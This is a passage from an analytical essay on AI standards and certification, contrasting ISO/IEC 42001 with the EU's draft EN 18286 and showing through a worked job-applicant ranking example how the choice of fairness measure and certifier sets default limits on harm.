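A standard has no legal effect until the Commission reviews and cites it, so the usual answer is that the Commission hasn't delegated anything. That answer depends on the Act giving reviewers a precise requirement to compare the standard with. If the Act required the tool to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, reviewers could see whether a standard met that. But if it says only "appropriate", almost any defensible figure will pass, and the committee has in effect made the decision. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation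 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for replacing the 2012 regulation, but clarifying that status wouldn't make the Act's requirements more precise.

A stronger defence of standards is that they can serve rights well once the law has settled how to balance those rights against other interests. For example, the AI Act requires two people to confirm each face recognition match. In setting that rule, elected politicians made a political choice between a suspect's liberty and the cost of extra staff. A standards committee can now work out how the system should record the two confirmations without deciding anything about liberty. BEUC similarly recommends that laws be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion.

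A standard written by a committee with too many company employees is still better than no standard. Without a standard, Parliament won't set a limit for the ranking tool, so the company will set its own, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, with no trade union or consumer group involved.

This is an argument for having a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard should carry a presumption of conformity on every point. A committee could specify how to measure the gap between equally qualified applicants, including the sample size and the groups to compare, and a company that followed the method could presume that its measurement was sound. Legislation, or a public authority that has to give reasons and defend them in court, would set the largest permissible gap. Bisconti and Galisai's division between general standards for methods and sector profiles for thresholds would make this fairly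 easy to arrange, as long as a public body, rather than another committee, approved the thresholds.

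## How the choice of certifier sets the default values

It is usually harder to tell who chose a limit in AI certification, such as the largest permissible gap in outcomes between equally qualified applicants, than who chose a limit set by law. A company usually picks a certifier because a customer has asked for a particular certificate, and it accepts that certifier's ideas of harm and fairness along with the audit. Unless somebody objects, those ideas become the default for the product and for the people it affects.

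### How a value becomes a checklist item

*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) argues that rights such as dignity and non-discrimination are too ambiguous to measure directly, so someone has to interpret them, choose metrics, balance conflicting values and decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, which the paper examines, divided these decisions among several actors.

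For the tool that ranks job applicants, the decisions come in five steps:

1. Someone decides whose harm counts as risk. The list might include lost sales, lawsuits and unfairly rejected applicants, or only the applicants.
2. Someone sets the tolerable level. The software company allows 20 places between equally qualified applicants, while its competitor allows 60.
3. Someone picks a measure to stand for a value. "Fair" might become a gap in places or a ratio between selection rates.
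4. Someone decides what evidence is enough. An auditor might accept the company's own test report or insist on a fresh test with ten thousand old applications.
5. Someone decides what falls outside the scope. If the scope is "applicant-ranking software", the certifier won't watch recruiters who read only the top ten names, or ask whether employers should rank people by software at all.

All five are moral or political choices, because they determine who is harmed by a mistake. By the time an auditor arrives, they have become checklist items such as "risk criteria documented" and "bias metric within threshold", which she can tick correctly without any opinion about fairness. That makes audits consistent, but everyone involved may forget that 20 places was a choice.

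### Two meanings of risk

The EU has had one open dispute over the first step. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, came out in December 2023, when the EU still needed a standard for the quality management that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. Adopting it would have saved years, but the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it didn't fully match the final Act, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later told the EU's Ombudswoman that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

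ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, and the company looks for risks that help or hinder its own objectives for AI. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard that the EU wrote instead, builds on the Act's definition and, like the European draft on logging, counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. To judge the severity of a risk to rights, a provider considers how many people it affects, whether the harm can be undone, and whether those at risk are children or especially exposed.

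| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act and the draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, good or bad | The probability of harm and its severity |
| What is at stake | The organisation's objectives; it also assesses consequences for individuals and societies | Mainly people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Purpose of the management system | To help the organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its objectives | To make sure the provider meets its obligations under the Act |
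| Design and testing | Requirements for processes, with controls the company selects | Verification and validation of each AI system |
| Serious incidents | No procedure for reporting to authorities | A procedure for reporting to authorities |

The last two rows draw on a comparison by BSI (2026), which calls EN 18286 an additional layer and "not a replacement for 42001". BSI sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it would lose business if clients thought EN 18286 replaced that standard, but the comparison is accurate.

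Suppose the software company wants to drop a check that catches unfairly low rankings of people with foreign qualifications, because the check slows the tool down and a faster tool would win two large customers. ISO/IEC 42001 treats the new customers as a good effect of uncertainty and the unfair rankings as a bad one, and lets the company weigh them against each other by its own criteria. The Act's calculation of risk doesn't include the new customers.

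ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate impact assessment that covers the applicants, but the company only has to consider the result. The Commission rightly saw this as too weak for a law that protects rights.

The two standards are otherwise very similar. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches almost all of the draft's main headings to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft adapts several clauses from the older standard. Its notable addition is a strategy for complying with regulations. An auditor could work through both standards in much the same order, but questions about "risk" would concern different people under each.

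#### The limit stays with the company

Replacing the standard changed whose harm the company had to consider, but the company still decided how much harm was tolerable. The draft European standard on risk management from CEN-CENELEC states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify what levels are acceptable. The company could therefore keep its 20-place limit, but would have to justify it by its effect on applicants.

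Annex A of the draft EN 18286 describes how a provider can consult affected people, such as applicants, or their representatives, including about which risks are acceptable. But the annex is informative and uses "should", so a company can skip the consultation and still conform. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support at its public enquiry and drew 1,288 comments, so the published wording may differ.

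### Two meanings of fairness

The choice of measure can matter as much as the definition of harm. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a law thesis, describes several mathematical measures of fairness. Statistical parity requires a system to select members of different groups at the same rate. Equalised odds requires the groups' selection rates to be equal among qualified people and, separately, among unqualified people.

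Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs at a large employer. Recruiters have rated all of them, and the tool then selects people for interview:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Selected in total | 52 | 31 |

The tool passes equalised odds perfectly. It fails statistical parity, because it selects 52% of the men and only 31% of the women. It also fails the looser American four-fifths rule, which compares the two rates:

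31 / 52 ≈ 0.60, which is below 0.8

To reach 0.8 without rejecting more men, the tool would have to select 11 more women. The recruiters had rated only six of the rejected women as qualified, so at least five of the 11 would be unqualified by their ratings, and the tool would then fail equalised odds.

Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Let T be the share of qualified applicants the tool selects and F the share of unqualified ones, with both the same for men and women. The four-fifths rule then requires:

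(0.3T + 0.7F) / (0.6T + 0.4F) ≥ 0.8, so F ≥ 0.47T

The tool now selects unqualified applicants an eighth as often as qualified ones. To satisfy both measures, it would have to select them almost half as often. An accurate tool must fail one of the measures as long as the recruiters rate twice as many men as women as qualified.

The recruiters' ratings may be wrong. If 20 of the 70 women they rated unqualified were actually qualified, and the tool selected two of these, it would have selected 26 of 50 qualified women, or 52%, compared with 80% of qualified men. The tool would still have passed an equalised odds test, because the test would have treated the recruiters' prejudiced ratings as accurate. It would have failed the four-fifths rule, which doesn't depend on the ratings, but it would also have failed that rule if the recruiters had been right.

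The company's own 20-place limit is weaker than either. A tool that placed every woman 15 places below an equally qualified man would meet this limit but could still keep many women off a shortlist of 50.

#### What a certifier would check

Under the four-fifths rule, a certifier would flag the ratio of 0.60. This rule of thumb comes from 1978 federal guidelines, and an employer with a low ratio can still defend its selection method by showing that it is related to the job. The rule's force also depends on politics. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. Such an order doesn't change how an auditor calculates the ratio, but it reduces the risk to an employer whose ratio is low.

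The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the AI Act, according to DIN, whose project notice lists an English draft dated November 2026. The published scope covers bias in data and bias from design choices but sets no measure or limit of its own. A certifier would therefore begin with the tool's specification. If the specification names equalised odds, the company could argue that the ratio of 0.60 is an expected result and not an unwanted bias, whereas the same ratio is a fault if the specification names statistical parity.

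Intended bias can do great damage. Deman describes a self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in childcare benefit applications. It used nationality as a risk factor and gave higher risk scores to people who weren't Dutch. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums, and some parents lost custody of their children. If a specification lists nationality as a risk factor, a check limited to unwanted bias could miss the central problem. Discrimination law and other parts of the Act would still apply.

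Deman concludes that the Act regulates the technical matter of bias and leaves the legal matter of discrimination to existing law. A company that meets the bias standard could therefore still lose a discrimination case. Equinet's 2025 guide for public bodies that enforce equality law, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination*, lists open challenges that include unclear thresholds and how fairness measures fit with the law.

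Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that drafters could make a standard too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They note that the existing international documents avoid the contested questions about bias. Leaving the choice to the company's specification also avoids those questions.

### A scheme that names its values

IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd, which it openly presents as a judgement about ethics. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For the ranking tool, an assessor might check whether applicants learn that software ranked them, who answers for mistakes, how different groups fare, and what happens to the CVs afterwards.

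Listing the four areas on the certificate is more honest than mentioning only "risk", because an applicant who cares about something else can see that it is missing. A trade union might object that none of the four areas directly addresses whether ranking software weakens workers' bargaining power.

The named values can still conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. To test for ethnic bias, the company needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which a strict view of privacy would discourage it from collecting. Du describes IEEE's approach as guidance that transcends jurisdictional boundaries. It can be used in many countries, but an assessor in a country that restricts ethnic data may have to resolve this conflict differently from one in the United States.

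### One tool before five certifiers

The table shows how much the verdict on the ranking tool would depend on which of the five kinds of certifier the software company chose.

| Certifier | What counts as harm | Who sets the limit | What the assessment leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier (ISO/IEC 42001) | Consequences for the company, individuals and societies, as the company assesses them | The company | Whether 20 places is too many |
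| Assessor under the AI Act; for this tool, the provider itself | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The company, though an authority can order it to correct the tool | Whether an outsider would agree with the company's test results |
| Functional-safety engineer | Injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | An engineering standard, based on the hazard; none applies to rankings | Whether the ranking is fair |
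| Specialist auditor of the frontier developer | Misuse, theft, unintended behaviour and wider social effects of the underlying model | The developer's safety policy and the auditor's judgement | How this tool treats a particular applicant |
| State certifier | Whatever the law lists; South Korea's covers life, safety and fundamental rights | The government or a body it authorises | Harms that the government has left off its list |

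If the tool ranked a woman last because of a career gap, the first certifier would treat this as a documented risk, the second would treat it as a possible breach of her rights, and the third would not notice it. The frontier developer's auditor would probably never hear of the tool. A state certifier might protect her well or badly, depending on the country.

She has no say in which assessor examines the tool. The company chooses, except where the law determines the choice, and it has good commercial reasons to prefer the certificate its customers recognise. Her complaint can go unexamined even if all the assessors are careful and honest.

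### How a default spreads

A default often spreads through purchasing. A bank's buyers might add "supplier holds ISO/IEC 42001" to their standard contract because a certificate is easier to check than a test report. Every supplier then needs the certificate, and some will demand it from their own suppliers. The contract in effect lets the supplier set the limit on unfair rankings, even if nobody at the bank decided that it should.

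Insurers can add pressure to certify by charging less to insure certified products. An insurer will favour measures that predict lawsuits in a country where rejected applicants often sue, but has little reason to ask about fairness where they rarely do.

National standards bodies spread defaults by adopting international documents. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Draft IS/ISO/IEC TR 24027* (2025) proposes to adopt the ISO/IEC report on bias word for word, and Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) lists Singapore's adoption of the same text. Standards Australia (2025) published a related specification on treating "unwanted bias", which CEN and CENELEC had also adopted. The word "unwanted" now also appears in the scope of the European draft. Adopting these documents doesn't make them compulsory, but it gives engineers in several countries the same starting point.

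A default is much harder to refuse when it has legal effect. Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but the European Ombudsman has observed that following them can in practice be a company's only way to show that it complies with the law.

#### Trade rules and foreign certifiers

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is also presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. A government that wants a different default must therefore be ready to explain why. The Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk is wrong for the Act's purposes would serve as one such explanation.

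The EU is stricter about who certifies. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a conformity assessment body from outside the EU can do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU's existing agreements cover listed sectors, so an agreement would have to include AI explicitly for foreign bodies to assess it. A foreign certifier can avoid the need for an agreement by setting up a company in a member state and seeking designation there, much as BSI relied on its Dutch subsidiary for medical devices after Brexit.

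Article 39 would matter to an American company that needed a notified body for its face-recognition systems. It does not affect the ranking tool, because the provider assesses that tool itself, regardless of where the provider is based.

A private buyer can accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from any country. This certificate, which lets a company set its own limits, is therefore easier to use abroad than a notified body's assessment under the EU AI Act, a law that protects rights. The Act's definitions can still spread beyond the EU, because any company that sells there must follow them and may prefer to build one version of its product for every market.

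### The case for shared defaults

Defenders of common standards can accept all this and still prefer a flawed default to none. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, describes companies that don't know which of the many AI rules to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply. It cites datasets containing more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Faveri and colleagues think more consistent rules would help trade, make it easier for new companies to enter a market, and stop multinationals from seeking out the most lenient regulator.

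A common measure also prevents companies from choosing the one that flatters them. Suppose a company can pick from five fairness measures after seeing its results, and has an even chance of passing each. If the results were independent, it would pass at least one measure 97% of the time:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the company could still usually find a good result to report. Its competitor would report a different measure, so an employer couldn't compare the two tools. If everyone had to report the same measure, critics could also focus on that one measure, and correcting it would improve every tool at once.

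A mistake in a common measure also affects everyone. If the measure compares men with women but ignores career gaps, every certified tool can penalize those gaps, and a woman returning to work may be rejected by one employer after another. Companies that chose their own measures would make different mistakes, and some of those companies might give her a fair chance.

Correcting a default also takes time. CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286 more than two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, even though the Commission could legally refuse the older standard and a committee was ready to write another. A group of rejected applicants has no legal power to refuse a standard and no committee ready to write a new one.

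Shared defaults are still better for measurement. The draft on bias could require every provider of a ranking tool to report both the ratio of selection rates and the accuracy for each group, whichever measure its specification used. An employer would then see the selection ratio of 0.60 beside the equal accuracy of 80%, and would have to ask why the recruiters had rated so few women qualified. A shared limit is harder to defend unless a legislature or an accountable public authority has chosen it.
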